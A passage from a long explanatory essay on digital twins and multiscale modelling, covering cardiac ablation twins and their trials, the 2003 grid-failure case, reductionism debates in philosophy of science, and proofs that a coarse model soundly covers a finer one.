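This gives 12.8 millimetres, so the beam seems to be about 6% less stiff than the model assumed.
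3. *Predict.* With the new stiffness, the sag would reach its 20-millimetre limit at 10.5 tonnes instead of 11.2.
4. *Decide.* The operator lowers the permitted load.
5. *Act.* Heavier trucks take another route, and the next permitted truck provides the next measurement.

The update changes both the *state* (how far the beam sags now) and a *parameter* (its stiffness). Correcting a parameter is riskier, because the new value affects every later prediction.

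### A heart, from ion channels to the electrocardiogram

Heart models are the most thoroughly tested medical twins. Many simulate ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm that often follows a heart attack. Scar tissue doesn't conduct electricity, and the damaged tissue around it conducts slowly. An electrical wave can therefore circle the scar and keep re-exciting muscle it has already passed. Doctors treat this with *ablation*, destroying the narrow strip of tissue that the wave depends on. That strip is hard to find because many patients can't tolerate the arrhythmia long enough for doctors to trace the wave's path.

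The model starts with ion channels, proteins that let charged atoms through a cell's membrane. The current through one type of channel is roughly

I = g × p × (V − E)

where g is the conductance with every channel open, p is the share that are open, V is the voltage across the membrane and E is the voltage at which the current stops. The share p responds to V with a delay. Adding up all the currents gives the voltage pulse of a single cell, which lasts about a third of a second.

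The next step joins the cells into tissue. Baek, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Outcomes of Computational Virtual Mapping-Guided Catheter Ablation*, use the standard equation, which we can write as

C ∂V/∂t = (1/β) ∇·(D∇V) − (I_ion + I_s)

Here C is the membrane's capacitance per unit area, β is the membrane area per unit volume and D is the conductivity of the tissue, which is higher along the muscle fibres than across them. I_ion is the total ion current and I_s is any current from a pacemaker. This is an effective equation, like the one for heat in a layered wall, because it replaces separate cells with continuous tissue. The approximation is least accurate in damaged muscle, where strands of surviving cells run between patches of scar.

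Finally, the currents throughout the heart produce voltages on the skin, which doctors record as an electrocardiogram. A model that includes the shape of the torso can simulate this recording, and *AI in the EP lab* describes comparing the simulated recording with the patient's actual one. This comparison is a useful but limited test of the whole chain. *Accounting for uncertainty in computational models of ventricular tachycardia improves ablation guidance* reports that modellers have to try several versions of the scar to find the simulated circuit that best matches the patient's recording.

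Surprisingly little of such a model comes from the patient. Waight, Prakosa and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Heart Digital Twins Detect Substrate Abnormalities in Scar-Dependent Ventricular Tachycardia*, built twins of 18 patients from these ingredients:

| Level | From the patient | From the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Ion channels | nothing | currents in a typical healthy human cell |
| Cells | location of damaged tissue | how damage changes the voltage pulse |
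| Tissue | shape of the heart, location of scar | conductivity, method for assigning fibre directions |
| Ablation | nothing | burns of 3.5 millimetres radius, through the full wall |

The shape and the scar came from an MRI scan with a resolution of 1.3 to 1.8 millimetres. The model's mesh was finer, at 0.4 millimetres, but it can't add detail about the scar that the scan missed.

Baek and colleagues used more electrical data from the patient. They modelled atrial fibrillation, a disordered rhythm of the heart's upper chambers, and measured voltages at about 1,000 points inside the heart. A fitted formula turned each voltage into a probability that the tissue there was fibrous, which works out at about 31% for half a millivolt and 9% for one millivolt. But the model changed the ion channels in fibrous tissue the same way for every patient, cutting three currents by 50 to 70% and raising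 a fourth by 111%.

Ablation changes the heart that the twin describes. To allow for this, Waight and colleagues paced the simulated heart from seven places until an arrhythmia started, simulated burning the arrhythmia's path, and paced again to see whether the burns had opened up a new circuit. They repeated this until no arrhythmia would start. The prediction still depends on the real burns matching the simulated ones, and Waight and colleagues warn that real burns often don't go all the way through a thick heart wall.

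The researchers then compared the twins' predictions with measurements taken inside the heart by doctors who didn't know what the twins had predicted. Within dense scar, 45.5% of recordings at predicted sites were abnormal, compared with 32.2% elsewhere. Of 26 zones where the wave slowed sharply, 21 were within 5 millimetres of a predicted site. Doctors could trace the arrhythmia in only four patients, and in three of them its path passed close to a predicted site. The predictions were clearly informative, but more than half of the recordings at predicted sites in dense scar looked normal.

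### What happened to the patients

Two randomised trials in South Korea tested simulation-guided ablation for atrial fibrillation. The earlier one, *Clinical Usefulness of Computational Modeling-Guided Persistent Atrial Fibrillation Ablation*, used a model to compare five patterns of burns and recommend the one that stopped the arrhythmia fastest. In the later trial, Baek and colleagues ran the simulation during the operation and used it to choose extra places to burn.

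For ventricular tachycardia, *Digital Twin-Guided Ablation for Ventricular Tachycardia* (2026) describes the first US trial, which the Food and Drug Administration limited to ten patients at one hospital. The institute IHU Liryc, whose spin-off company supplied the technology, summarises a larger European trial, InEurHeart, in *Treatment of ventricular tachycardia* (2026).

| Trial | Patients | Comparison group | Free of recurrence |
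|---|---|---|---|
| *Clinical Usefulness of Computational Modeling-Guided Persistent Atrial Fibrillation Ablation* | 118 | ablation by the doctor's experience | 79% against 60% |
| Baek and colleagues | 170 | standard ablation | 75% against 58% |
| IHU Liryc | 113 | conventional ablation | 77% against 67% |
| *Digital Twin-Guided Ablation for Ventricular Tachycardia* | 10 | none | 10 of 10 |

The result of Baek and colleagues is the best evidence here that a simulation helped. It is unlikely to be due to chance, and both groups received about 3,000 seconds of ablation, so the guided patients didn't simply get more burning. But the doctors knew which patients were in which group, and the control group didn't get a matching set of extra burns. A trial that gave control patients extra burns in places chosen without the model would show whether the model's choice matters. Baek and colleagues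 point out that extra burns placed without a model had not helped patients in earlier trials. The result applies only to hearts that doctors could map, since 52 of the 222 enrolled patients dropped out before randomisation when mapping failed.

The ten-patient trial is harder to interpret. Johns Hopkins University's *Digital twin hearts deliver 100% success in arrhythmia trial* reports that all ten patients were free of arrhythmia more than a year later, although two had a brief episode while healing. It compares this with a long-term success rate of 60% for ordinary ablation. If the true rate for these patients were 60%, the chance of ten successes out of ten would be only 0.6%. But the 60% comes from other patients, and the team that developed the method ran the trial at its own hospital. Even without these problems, ten out of ten is compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%.

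The InEurHeart trial shows how loosely people use the word "twin". The University Hospital of Bordeaux's *Computed Tomography-Guided Catheter Ablation for Ventricular Tachycardia* describes using a CT scan to choose where to ablate. The twin is a three-dimensional picture of the scar, not a simulation of the heartbeat. The trial's main aim was to shorten the operation, and CT guidance cut the average from 149 minutes to 120. The difference in recurrence is much less certain. With about 56 patients in each group, the 95% interval runs from roughly 6 percentage points worse to 26 points better.

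Azzouz's *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Image-Guided Ablation vs. Conventional Ablation* found no difference in quality-adjusted life years between the InEurHeart groups. The estimated saving to the health system was €3,590 per patient, but its 95% range included zero. *Preprocedural Substrate Visualization and Image Integration Based on Late Enhancement Computed Tomography* reports that, among patients whose disease did not come from blocked arteries, 57% stayed free of the arrhythmia with CT guidance and 52% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

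A model of blood flow in the coronary arteries has gone further than any of these. It takes the arteries' shape from a CT scan and calculates whether a narrowing restricts the flow enough to matter. According to *Digital twins for cardiac electrophysiology*, researchers have checked it against measurements inside the arteries and tested it in randomised trials, and regulators in Europe and the United States have cleared it. The model answers one narrow question, and doctors can check the answer directly.

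### Engines and power grids

The idea of a digital twin came from engineering. NASA's 2012 definition, which the National Academies quote, describes an "ultra-realistic" model that mirrors the life of one flying vehicle and may include its propulsion, life support and heat shielding. The Academies themselves require only that a twin be detailed enough for the decision at hand. In one of their examples, engineers update the twin of an aircraft engine after each flight and use it to plan maintenance.

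People repeatedly told the Academies' committee that the publicity for such twins outweighed the evidence that they work. The committee also identifies a bottleneck in joining component twins into a twin of a whole complex system. Engineers still lack good ways to calculate the combined uncertainty and to reconcile the different models' assumptions.

Power grids are a better-documented case. Their operators were running this loop decades before it was called a digital twin. In the control room, a program called a *state estimator* collects readings of voltage and power every few minutes and finds the state of the grid that fits them best. A second program then calculates what would happen if any one line failed, so that operators can reroute power in advance.

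On 14 August 2003, this system failed at MISO, which oversaw much of the grid in the American Midwest. The model still treated a power line as working after it had gone out of service, so the readings no longer matched the model. An analyst turned off the automatic runs to fix the problem and forgot to turn them back on. When colleagues noticed, the program failed again because the model was also missing a second line outage. The US–Canadian task force that investigated concluded that MISO was effectively without these tools from 12:15 to 16:04. Within minutes, a blackout spread that cut off power to about 50 million people. It had several other causes, including overgrown trees and a failed alarm system at an Ohio utility, but a working twin could have warned the operators.

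### A twin of the Earth

Destination Earth applies the idea to the whole planet, using the kilometre-scale models whose cloud and rain errors were discussed earlier. ECMWF's *Destination Earth moves into its third phase* says that the project's digital twins became operational in the second phase and that the third phase runs until June 2028.

Destination Earth's weather forecasts fit the definition of a twin fairly well, since new observations keep correcting the starting state. Its climate projections fit less well, because there are no observations from 2050 yet to correct a projection for that year. Users can instead ask "what if" questions. AlphaGalileo's *Destination Earth digital twin to improve AI climate and weather predictions* mentions "storylines", which replay a past event in a world 2 °C warmer. These runs usually keep the large-scale winds close to those observed but make the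 air and sea warmer. They can show a city how much more rain a known storm might bring, but not how often such storms will occur.

ECMWF and the European Space Agency (ESA) both help build the system, so their accounts are not independent. ESA's *Europe's digital Earth gets ready to grow user community* describes the aim of the third phase as moving "beyond technical excellence" to "tangible value" for users, which reads as a goal not yet reached.

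### How often anyone checks

*A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications* compared 149 studies, published between January 2017 and July 2024, with the Academies' definition. Only 18, or 12%, met it in full. Another 9% were *digital shadows*, in which data flow from the patient to the model but not back. Only two studies mentioned verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, validation checks that the equations match reality, and uncertainty quantification estimates the error bars on the predictions.

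Some of the others may have done such checks under different names. *Healthcare Digital Twins Across Scales* cautions that the exact number depends on how the reviewers counted, but reports the same general pattern in its own set of studies. It also distinguishes between several kinds of tests that researchers call validation. Testing a model on the patients used to build it is much easier than testing it at another hospital or in a later year.

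Most of the heart models above would not meet the strict definition either, because doctors build each one from a single scan or map and use it for one decision. The clinical trials are therefore evidence for personalised models, but they provide almost no evidence about whether continual updating works.

### Whether updating repairs errors or hides them

The case for updating a model is that the real system changes as engines wear, scars heal and technicians replace sensors, so a model that was right last year slowly becomes wrong. The best evidence comes from weather forecasting. Even a very good model's forecasts would diverge from the actual weather within a few weeks if it received no new observations, but regular updates keep it useful indefinitely.

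The case against is that an update can make a wrong model fit the data. Suppose a crack is spreading through the bridge beam, and the sag under the same load grows by 0.1 millimetres a week. The twin doesn't include the crack, so each week the program lowers the stiffness a little to match the sensor. Its forecast for the following week is then wrong by only 0.1 millimetres, less than 1% of the sag. After 12 weeks the estimated stiffness has fallen by 9%, but the forecasts still look excellent, and they will until the beam breaks. Without updates, the model would by now be wrong by 1.2 millimetres, and an engineer would probably inspect the beam.

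Updating works when the program adjusts what actually changed. If rust had thinned the beam evenly, the same readings would have justified the same updates. The sag data can't distinguish the two cases, so the problem of separating a parameter from model discrepancy recurs with every weekly update.

Engineers can make hidden errors easier to see by watching the corrections. Random errors should push the stiffness up about as often as down, so twelve reductions in a row mean that something is wrong with the beam or the model. Engineers can also measure more quantities than the program can adjust. MISO's program could adjust its estimate of the voltages but not its map of the lines, so a wrong map produced a mismatch that people noticed. If it could also have adjusted the properties of every line, it might have matched the measurements with a model of a grid that didn't exist. Other options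 are to keep an old copy of the model running for comparison or to reserve some sensors for testing only.

The National Academies treat this as an open research problem. They want validation to continue as long as the twin is in use, because a test of last month's model doesn't cover this month's. *Closed-loop cognitive state control*, a proposal for a twin of a person's mental state, includes rules for validating the model and reverting to an earlier version. It also argues that a real twin must learn from the consequences of its own advice.

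Checking a digital twin's predictions is hard because acting on them can remove the evidence. If an airline's twin predicts that a turbine blade will crack and mechanics replace the blade, nobody finds out whether it would have cracked in service. A twin that raises too many false alarms can therefore have the same perfect safety record as an accurate one. To tell them apart, the airline would have to inspect the blades it removes or test some of them until they fail.

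## Whether large-scale behaviour reduces to small-scale physics

Most of the coarse models described so far need information that the fine model doesn't supply. An engineer who homogenizes a wall has to know the pattern of its materials, and a heart twin needs a scan of the scar. Some philosophers of science conclude that large-scale behaviour doesn't reduce to small-scale physics. Others reply that it does, even if nobody can do the calculation from the bottom up.

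### The tyranny of scales

Much of the case against reduction comes from Robert Batterman, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh. In steel, atomic bonds matter most at the smallest lengths, grain boundaries and tiny cracks matter most at intermediate lengths, and a whole beam looks uniform. The *tyranny of scales* is the difficulty of connecting models made for such different behaviour. In *The Tyranny of Scales*, Batterman (2011) argues that attempts to model realistic materials from the atoms up have widely failed, and that this pushed physicists towards continuum equations.

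One problem is that simple averages discard structure at the middle scales. In *A Middle Way*, a review of Batterman's book of the same name, Franklin and Robertson (2022) point out that a material's conductivity depends on whether its conducting part is connected, as well as on how much of it there is. Suppose a sheet is made of equal parts of two materials, one with conductivity 100 and the other with conductivity 1. If the poor conductor forms separate round patches, each surrounded by the good one, the sheet's effective conductivity is about 34. If we swap the two materials, it is about 2.9. The plain average is 50.5 in both cases.

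In *Steel and bone*, Batterman and Green apply the argument to a steel beam. They say an atomic model would give the wrong stiffness because it leaves out the voids, cracks and grain boundaries. That is true of a model of a small sample of perfect lattice, but a full atomic description of the beam would include all of these features, since they are just arrangements of atoms. The laws governing the atoms don't determine which arrangement a particular beam has, because that depends on how the mill rolled and cooled it.

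Stiffness is also a weak example. A single crystal of iron is more than twice as stiff in some directions as in others. If the grains point in random directions, two standard ways of averaging over them give 193 and 227 gigapascals, and the measured value of 210 lies between them. Even this calculation needs a fact from the middle scale, namely how the grains are oriented, since rolling can line them up. Strength supports Batterman and Green better, because heat treatment can change it severalfold while hardly affecting stiffness.

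### Starting in the middle

Batterman and Green recommend *middle-out* modelling, which starts at an intermediate scale and works up and down from there. They draw on a 1969 lecture by the physicist Julian Schwinger and on the biologist Denis Noble, who models the heart starting from its cells. Noble starts there because the modeller can use the higher-level analysis to decide which molecular details to keep.

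For steel, the middle scale is a representative volume, and the modeller has to measure its structure. One way is to drop line segments of a fixed length onto an image of the material and count how often both ends land in the same component. This count is identical for the two sheets above, because swapping the materials doesn't change whether two ends match. But one sheet conducts nearly twelve times as well as the other, so the modeller also needs other measurements, such as which material is connected.

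Bone has a dense outer shell and a spongy interior of thin struts. Much of the rise in fracture risk with age is independent of changes in bone density. Batterman and Green compare images of spongy bone from a man of 21 and a woman of 65. Even at equal density, the older bone's more open network of struts would probably break more easily.

In 2008, Cristofolini, Viceconti and colleagues proposed a model of the human thigh bone. It starts at the scale of the whole bone, because that is where the fracture happens, and takes information from models at larger and smaller scales.

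| Model | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Body | forces on the bone during movement, from 9 body segments and 84 muscles |
| Whole bone | a finite-element mesh based on the patient's CT scan |
| Tissue | stiffness and breaking limits of the two kinds of bone |
| Cells (still in development) | how the bone rebuilds itself over a 197-day cycle |

Scale separation is weaker in biological materials than in steel. The grains in a steel beam are about 100,000 times smaller than the beam, while in biology the gap is often a few powers of ten or less. Some researchers doubt that certain biological materials have a representative volume. Still, Batterman and Green acknowledge in a footnote that a five-step homogenization starting from bone's smallest constituents can predict its stiffness. In bone, as in steel, working from the bottom up predicts stiffness much better than fracture.

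### Theories as patchworks

Franklin's *How the Reductionist Should Respond to the Multiscale Argument* (2021) discusses two other critics of reduction, Julia Bursten and Mark Wilson. Bursten's example is a crack simulation of the kind described earlier, which joined quantum, atomic and continuum models. In a passage Franklin quotes, she argues that quantum mechanics lacks the concepts to account for pressure waves, elastic strain and thermal fluctuations.

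That seems too strong, since physicists routinely use quantum mechanics to describe heat and vibration in crystals. The quantum region in the silicon simulation had only about 280 atoms, too few to contain a large pressure wave, but a bigger calculation could include one.

Bursten's work on how the models join is more persuasive. The philosopher Eric Winsberg argued that algorithms connect the models in such a simulation, and that the models don't relate to each other as parts to a whole. Bursten (2016), in *Multiscale Modeling in Nanoscience*, adds that modellers develop these algorithms in different ways. Bursten (2018), in *Conceptual Strategies and Inter-Theory Relations*, traces the differences to the physics in each component model. In the silicon simulation, for example, modellers had to invent silogens to join the models.

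Wilson argues that a scientific theory is often a façade, "an uneven pile of pasteboard cutouts" that looks like a single structure only from certain angles. In classical mechanics, for example, the basic objects are rigid bodies in some problems and point masses or continuous materials in others. The formula for the sagging beam mixes similar idealisations, with continuous steel, rigid supports and a load acting at a single point. Taken literally, a point load would cause infinite stress in the steel beneath it, yet the formula still gives the right sag. If Wilson is right, often only particular uses of a theory can be reduced, because there is no single theory behind them.

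### Deriving one theory from another

Whether any of this counts against reduction depends on the definition. The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the classic one in 1961. In *Nagelian reduction*, we derive one theory from a more basic theory, with the help of definitions that translate between their terms:

basic theory + bridging definitions ⇒ coarse theory

The ideal gas is the standard example. For N molecules bouncing around in a box of volume V, Newton's laws and some simple statistics give the pressure p:

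pV = (2/3) N × (average kinetic energy of a molecule)

The bridging definition introduces the missing term, temperature, by setting the average kinetic energy equal to (3/2)kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Substituting this gives the ideal gas law, pV = NkT. Batterman and Green accept that averaging works for an ideal gas but think it fails for materials with structure at the middle scales.

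Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, argues that *emergence* is compatible with reduction, though many writers treat them as opposites. He calls behaviour emergent if it is novel and robust compared with, for example, the behaviour of the system's parts. He argues that novel behaviour can appear when we let some number N go to infinity, and that we can deduce what happens in that limit. This is his answer to the worry that novel behaviour can't be deduced, because a valid deduction adds nothing to its premises.

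One of his examples is Henri Poincaré's roulette wheel. Suppose the wheel is biased, so that it stops at a position x between 0 and 1 with probability density 2x. Divide it into N equal pairs of sectors, each red and then black. The probability of red is

1/2 − 1/(4N)

With one pair, this is 25%. With 18 pairs, it is 48.6%, and in the limit it is exactly one half. Other densities give the same limit, so the result is robust. It is also novel, because we derived equal chances from a description of the bias that doesn't include them.

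Butterfield doesn't think the infinite limit is physically real. For him, the real emergent behaviour is the weaker kind that already occurs at finite N, such as the nearly even chances with 18 pairs. This behaviour is also less robust, because for any fixed number of sectors, someone could rig the wheel so that it always stops on red.

In a companion paper, *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* (2011), Butterfield distinguishes emergence from *supervenience*, the claim that the small-scale facts fix all the large-scale ones. He thinks supervenience often holds but explains little. It doesn't identify which small-scale facts matter, and a modeller needs to know that.

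The argument over infinite limits is sharpest for phase transitions. Thermodynamics describes them with sudden jumps, but for a finite number of particles statistical mechanics normally gives smooth curves. If N spins always point the same way as one another, their average alignment in a magnetic field is tanh(Nh), where h is the strength of the field's effect on one spin relative to the thermal energy. The alignment rises from −0.96 to 0.96 as h goes from −2/N to 2/N. For 10²⁰ spins, the curve is still smooth but looks like a jump.

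Butterfield and Bouatta (2011), in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions*, disagree with philosophers who hold that the infinite limit is physically real in a strong sense. They point out that an infinite number of constituents would be hard to reconcile with the existence of atoms. Their objection seems right, but a modeller who uses the limit still has to show that the real system is large enough for the limit to be accurate.

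### Why a coarse model works

Franklin accepts that modelling from the bottom up often fails, and he rejects *methodological reductionism*, the view that the best way to model a system is to start from its smallest parts. He instead defends *worldly reductionism*, the view that small-scale facts explain why larger-scale models succeed. To support this view, he has to show why most changes in the fine detail barely affect a coarse variable.

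Woodward (2023), in *Batter (Man)ing Fundamentalism*, defines a similar idea called *conditional irrelevance*. Fine detail is conditionally irrelevant to an outcome if changing it makes no difference to that outcome once the coarse variables are fixed. This closely matches the condition for a perfect score on the evolve-then-coarsen test. Woodward stresses that conditional irrelevance comes in degrees and depends on the outcome of interest. The Navier-Stokes equations, for example, need a fluid's viscosity but very little other information about its molecules.

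Franklin tests his view on dislocations in steel, an example Batterman and Wilson had used against reduction. Scaling up a perfect lattice overestimates steel's strength. By the textbook estimate, sliding one plane of iron atoms over the next takes a shear stress of about 13 gigapascals, but structural steel yields at roughly 0.15. It yields at the lower stress because it contains dislocations, whose movement also protects the atomic bonds from stresses that would otherwise crack the metal.

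The Peierls–Nabarro model explains dislocations in terms of the lattice. It takes energy both to push atoms out of line, which favours a narrow dislocation, and to strain the crystal on either side, which favours a wide one. The dislocation settles at the width that minimises the total energy, and that width depends on only a few properties of the lattice.

If the model treats the lattice as continuous, a dislocation can slide without resistance. Adding up the energy atom by atom instead gives a row of small barriers. The stress needed to push a dislocation over them is

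σ = (2μ / (1 − ν)) e^(−2πd / (b(1 − ν)))

Here μ is the shear stiffness, ν measures how much the material narrows when stretched, d is the distance between the sliding planes, and b is the length of one slip. With ν = 0.3, the stress is 0.0004μ when d/b is 1 and about 36 times as much, 0.013μ, when d/b is 0.6. Metals tend to have a high d/b, so their dislocations move and the metal bends, while ceramics have a low d/b and crack.

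The same account explains where the dislocation model stops working. Near the melting point, the lattice can become too irregular to distinguish dislocations from the surrounding disorder. Dislocations also can't pass through cementite, the hard iron carbide in steel, so a model that assumes they move freely fails near it.

This is good evidence for Franklin's distinction, but explaining a property is easier than calculating it accurately. Near d/b = 1, a 10% error in that ratio changes the predicted stress by a factor of about 2.5. Franklin acknowledges that some inputs may come from experiments or from models at other scales, and he doesn't extend the explanation to a whole rail. Woodward raises a related objection to looser definitions of reduction, arguing that a derivation which uses large-scale information hasn't explained the large-scale behaviour from the small-scale theory alone.

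Batterman's further challenge is to explain why materials made of different atoms behave alike. A separate derivation for each material would make the similarity look like a coincidence. Franklin and Robertson agree that this needs an explanation, and that the renormalization group supplies one for behaviour near critical points. This explanation relies on the system looking similar at different magnifications, and they argue that the forces between molecules explain why it does. Batterman denies that such explanations are bottom-up derivations. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a derivation, which no experiment could settle.

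### What a builder needs

If Nagelian reduction holds, someone building a composite model could in principle derive every coarse model from the finest one. The builder would still have to supply the bridging definitions and the arrangement of the material, which for the steel beam means the sizes of the grains and the location of the cementite. A better force field for iron can't provide this information, but microscopes and the mill's records can.

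A reductionist might reply that the middle scale is unnecessary. If one rule takes us from atoms to grains and another from grains to the beam, we can combine them and go straight from atoms to the beam. Woodward answers that this doesn't explain why scientists keep using the middle step. One practical reason is that nobody can measure the position of every atom in a beam, but a metallurgist can measure its grains.

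Batterman's position implies that builders should start with such measurements. Wilson's implies that they should also be careful where one model passes quantities to another, because a word like "stress" may rest on different assumptions in each model.

Rice (2024) argues in *Beyond Reduction and Emergence* that philosophers should worry less about whether reduction holds and help modellers choose a suitable method. The choice depends partly on how far the large-scale behaviour is independent of fine detail, how much the middle-scale structure varies from place to place, and how many scales lie between the small and the large. It also depends on whether the modeller wants a fixed property or an equation for change over time.

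One of his cases is a model by Martha Garlick and colleagues of a disease spreading among mule deer in Utah. They combined habitat data in 30-metre blocks into a model with 9-kilometre blocks. The deer spread out at 2.01 square kilometres a day over rock but only 0.52 in mixed forest. For a landscape with equal amounts of each, the plain average is about 1.27. But deer spend more time where they move slowly, so the correct value in this kind of model is the harmonic mean, 0.83. The coarse model gave very similar results to the detailed one in about 1/42,000 of the time. The harmonic mean depends only on the proportions of each habitat, whereas for the conducting sheet the arrangement matters too. A builder has to find out for each link whether the arrangement matters.

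Franklin's view requires the most work, because every coarse variable needs its own explanation of why fine detail doesn't affect it and when it starts to. That work is especially valuable in a composite model. An engineer who uses the dislocation model alone may know not to apply it to cementite, but in a composite, another program could pass it that case. The builder therefore has to write down each model's limits and make the composite check them as it runs.

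## Proving that a coarse model covers a finer one

A composite model that checks its limits as it runs can stop when it exceeds them, but a safety proof has to be finished before the system starts. The proof needs a guarantee that the coarse model includes every behavior of the fine model. Computer scientists developed such guarantees for circuits and software, and control engineers have extended them to systems described by differential equations.

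### From equality to containment

The evolve-then-coarsen test asks whether coarsening the fine result, C(F(x)), gives the same answer as running the coarse model, G(C(x)). A safety proof can manage with less. Let the coarse model allow several next states instead of one, so that G gives a set. The condition is then

C(F(x)) lies in G(C(x)), for every fine state x

A coarse model is a *sound abstraction* of a finer one if it permits every behaviour of the finer model, as described in the coarse variables.

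A coarse model can cover a finer one without predicting a single outcome for every state, as the earlier row of black and white cells shows. When a pair counted as black if at least one of its cells was black, every coarse rule with a single outcome was wrong for some row. But the rule "a white pair stays white, and a black pair may become either" is sound. It is enough to prove that white pairs never turn black, though not to determine whether black pairs stay black.

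A *simulation relation* is a more general way to match the two models. It pairs fine states with coarse states so that

1. paired states look the same to an observer, and
2. for every step the fine model can take, the coarse model has a step that leads to another pair.

If every fine starting state also has a coarse partner, the coarse model *simulates* the fine one. A *bisimulation* is a simulation in both directions, so the fine model can also match every step of the coarse one.

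Safety carries over from the coarse model to the fine one by induction. The first state of any fine run has a coarse partner, and each later step keeps the two paired, so some coarse run looks the same throughout. If no coarse run reaches an unsafe state, no fine run does either. The reverse doesn't hold for a simulation, since an unsafe coarse run may have no counterpart in the fine model. A failed check is therefore inconclusive, as Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation*.

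None of this works for a coarse model fitted to data. Fitting makes the typical difference between the two models small, but the induction requires every step of every run of the finer model to have a match in the coarse one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls for the world model in a safety proof to overapproximate all relevant effects where feasible.

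### Replacing a hidden block with a disturbance

Take the two metal blocks again, with d = 10:

x′ = −x + y

y′ = x − 10y

If x starts within 1 of zero and y starts within 0.1 of zero, both stay within those ranges. At y = 0.1 the rate of change of y is x − 1, which can't be positive while x is at most 1. At x = 1 the rate of change of x is −1 + y, which is at most −0.9 while y is at most 0.1. The same holds with the signs reversed, so neither variable can be the first to leave its range.

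Eliminating y exactly required a memory integral. Here we can simply replace it with a disturbance w, which may take any value up to 0.1 in size at any moment:

X′ = −X + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1

Whatever y does, w could do too, so this model covers the original. Solving it gives

|X(t)| ≤ e^(−t) |X(0)| + 0.1 (1 − e^(−t))

We can therefore use the coarse model to prove that x settles within 0.1 of zero. This is correct but weaker than showing that x goes to zero, as it in fact does, because the coarse model omits the link that makes y shrink along with x.

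The memoryless equation from earlier, X′ = −0.9X, is much more accurate. Suppose the blocks start at x = 1 and y = 0, and the safety specification requires x to be below 0.0113 at time 5.

| Model | x at time 5 | Is x below 0.0113? |
|---|---|---|
| Both blocks | 0.0115 | no |
| Memoryless equation | 0.0111 | yes |
| Disturbance model | at most 0.106 | can't tell |

The memoryless equation is off by only 4%, but it leads to the wrong conclusion. The disturbance model is much too imprecise to be useful here, but it doesn't certify anything false.

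We can get most of the accuracy back by bounding the closure's error. The memoryless equation assumes that y = 0.1x. Write z for the difference, y − 0.1x. The two original equations then give

x′ = −0.9x + z

z′ = 0.09x − 10.1z

Since x stays within 1, z falls below 0.009 in less than one time unit from any permitted starting value. If we now treat z as the disturbance, we can use the coarse model to prove that x settles within 0.01 of zero. The model still has one variable, but its guarantee is ten times tighter. So a closure can be part of a sound abstraction if we prove a limit on its error in every permitted state.

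### Staying within a fixed distance

Exact matching is too strict for most physical systems, which engineers observe through imperfect sensors. Girard and Pappas (2007) relaxed this requirement in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*. In an *approximate simulation*, the observations of paired states only have to match to within a distance δ, called the precision. If the relation holds in both directions, it is an *approximate bisimulation*. To prove safety, we enlarge the unsafe set by δ. If the coarse model can't reach the enlarged set, the fine model can't reach the original one.

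To find δ, they use a *simulation function* V, which depends on the states of both models and meets two conditions:

V ≥ the distance between what the two models show

for every fine input, some coarse input keeps V from increasing

The coarse input may depend on the fine one. If V starts at 0.03, the models can therefore never be more than 0.03 apart.

For the two blocks and the memoryless equation, one such function is

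V = |x − X| + 0.1 |y − 0.1x| + 0.01 |x|

The closure error z pushes x and X apart at a rate of at most |z|. The second term of V falls fast enough to offset this, and the third covers the small amount by which x keeps regenerating z. If X starts equal to x, V starts at no more than 0.03, so the memoryless equation's X stays within 0.03 of x for all time. This bound is still too loose to show whether x meets the 0.0113 limit. But if the limit at time 5 were 0.05, the bound would prove that x meets it, because the prediction of 0.011 plus the maximum error of 0.03 is 0.041.

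Finding V by hand is rarely this easy. For linear systems, V is usually the square root of a quadratic expression, and standard software can search for the coefficients. For polynomial systems without inputs, *Approximate Simulation Relations for Hybrid Systems* (Girard, Julius and Pappas, 2007) describes a search for expressions that are sums of squares and so can't be negative. For two arbitrary systems, *Robust Approximate Simulation for Hierarchical Control of Linear Systems under Disturbances* (2020) calls the problem difficult and open.

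*Incrementally stable* systems, in which runs with the same inputs converge even from different starting states, are another favourable case. *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems* (2007) uses this property to replace a continuous system with one that jumps between points on a grid. For x′ = −x with a time step of 1 and a grid spacing of 0.1, each step shrinks the existing error to 37% and rounding adds at most 0.05, so the error never exceeds 0.08. Covering the range from −1 to 1 at this spacing takes 21 points for one variable and about 17 trillion for ten.

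In a stochastic version, V only has to avoid increasing on average. The probability that the models ever differ by more than δ is then at most V(0)/δ. If V starts at 0.03, the chance of a gap above 0.3 is at most 10%. Persistent noise usually makes the average of V rise. If it rises by at most c per unit time, the bound over a run of length T becomes (V(0) + cT)/δ, which gives no information once T is large enough to push it above 1.

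A good approximation can save a lot of work. Girard and Pappas checked a linear system with 100 variables on a 700-megahertz computer.

| Model | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 variables | 51 seconds | safe |
| 10 variables | about 4 seconds | safe |
| 6 variables | under 1 second | inconclusive |

The times for the smaller models include the time taken to find the bisimulation function. The system had six unstable directions, and both small models kept all of them. Girard and Pappas note that the six-variable model might have been enough if the system had been further from the unsafe set.

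Girard and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves in a plane under a controller with six modes. Its motion takes six variables to describe, and the calculation on this full model never finished. They replaced the full model with a two-variable one that keeps the switching logic and follows the robot's position to within 0.4 units. They used the smaller model to prove that the robot stays in a ring around the origin forever.

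### Joining guarantees

*Assume-guarantee contracts* are meant to avoid redoing the proof for a whole machine whenever one part changes. Each contract states what a component must do if its surroundings behave as assumed. The definition in *Composition and Merging of Assume-Guarantee Contracts Are Tensor Products* (2024) makes explicit that the component need not meet the guarantee if the assumption fails.

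We have already used two contracts without calling them that. The first block keeps x within 1 if y stays within 0.1, and the hidden block keeps y within 0.1 if x stays within 1. Combining them is valid, though it looks circular, because both bounds hold at the start and neither can be the first to break.

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, give general rules for such arguments. Their components have outputs that depend only on the current state, which rules out the algebraic loops that trouble co-simulation. For a component with state s and input i, the proof has to show that

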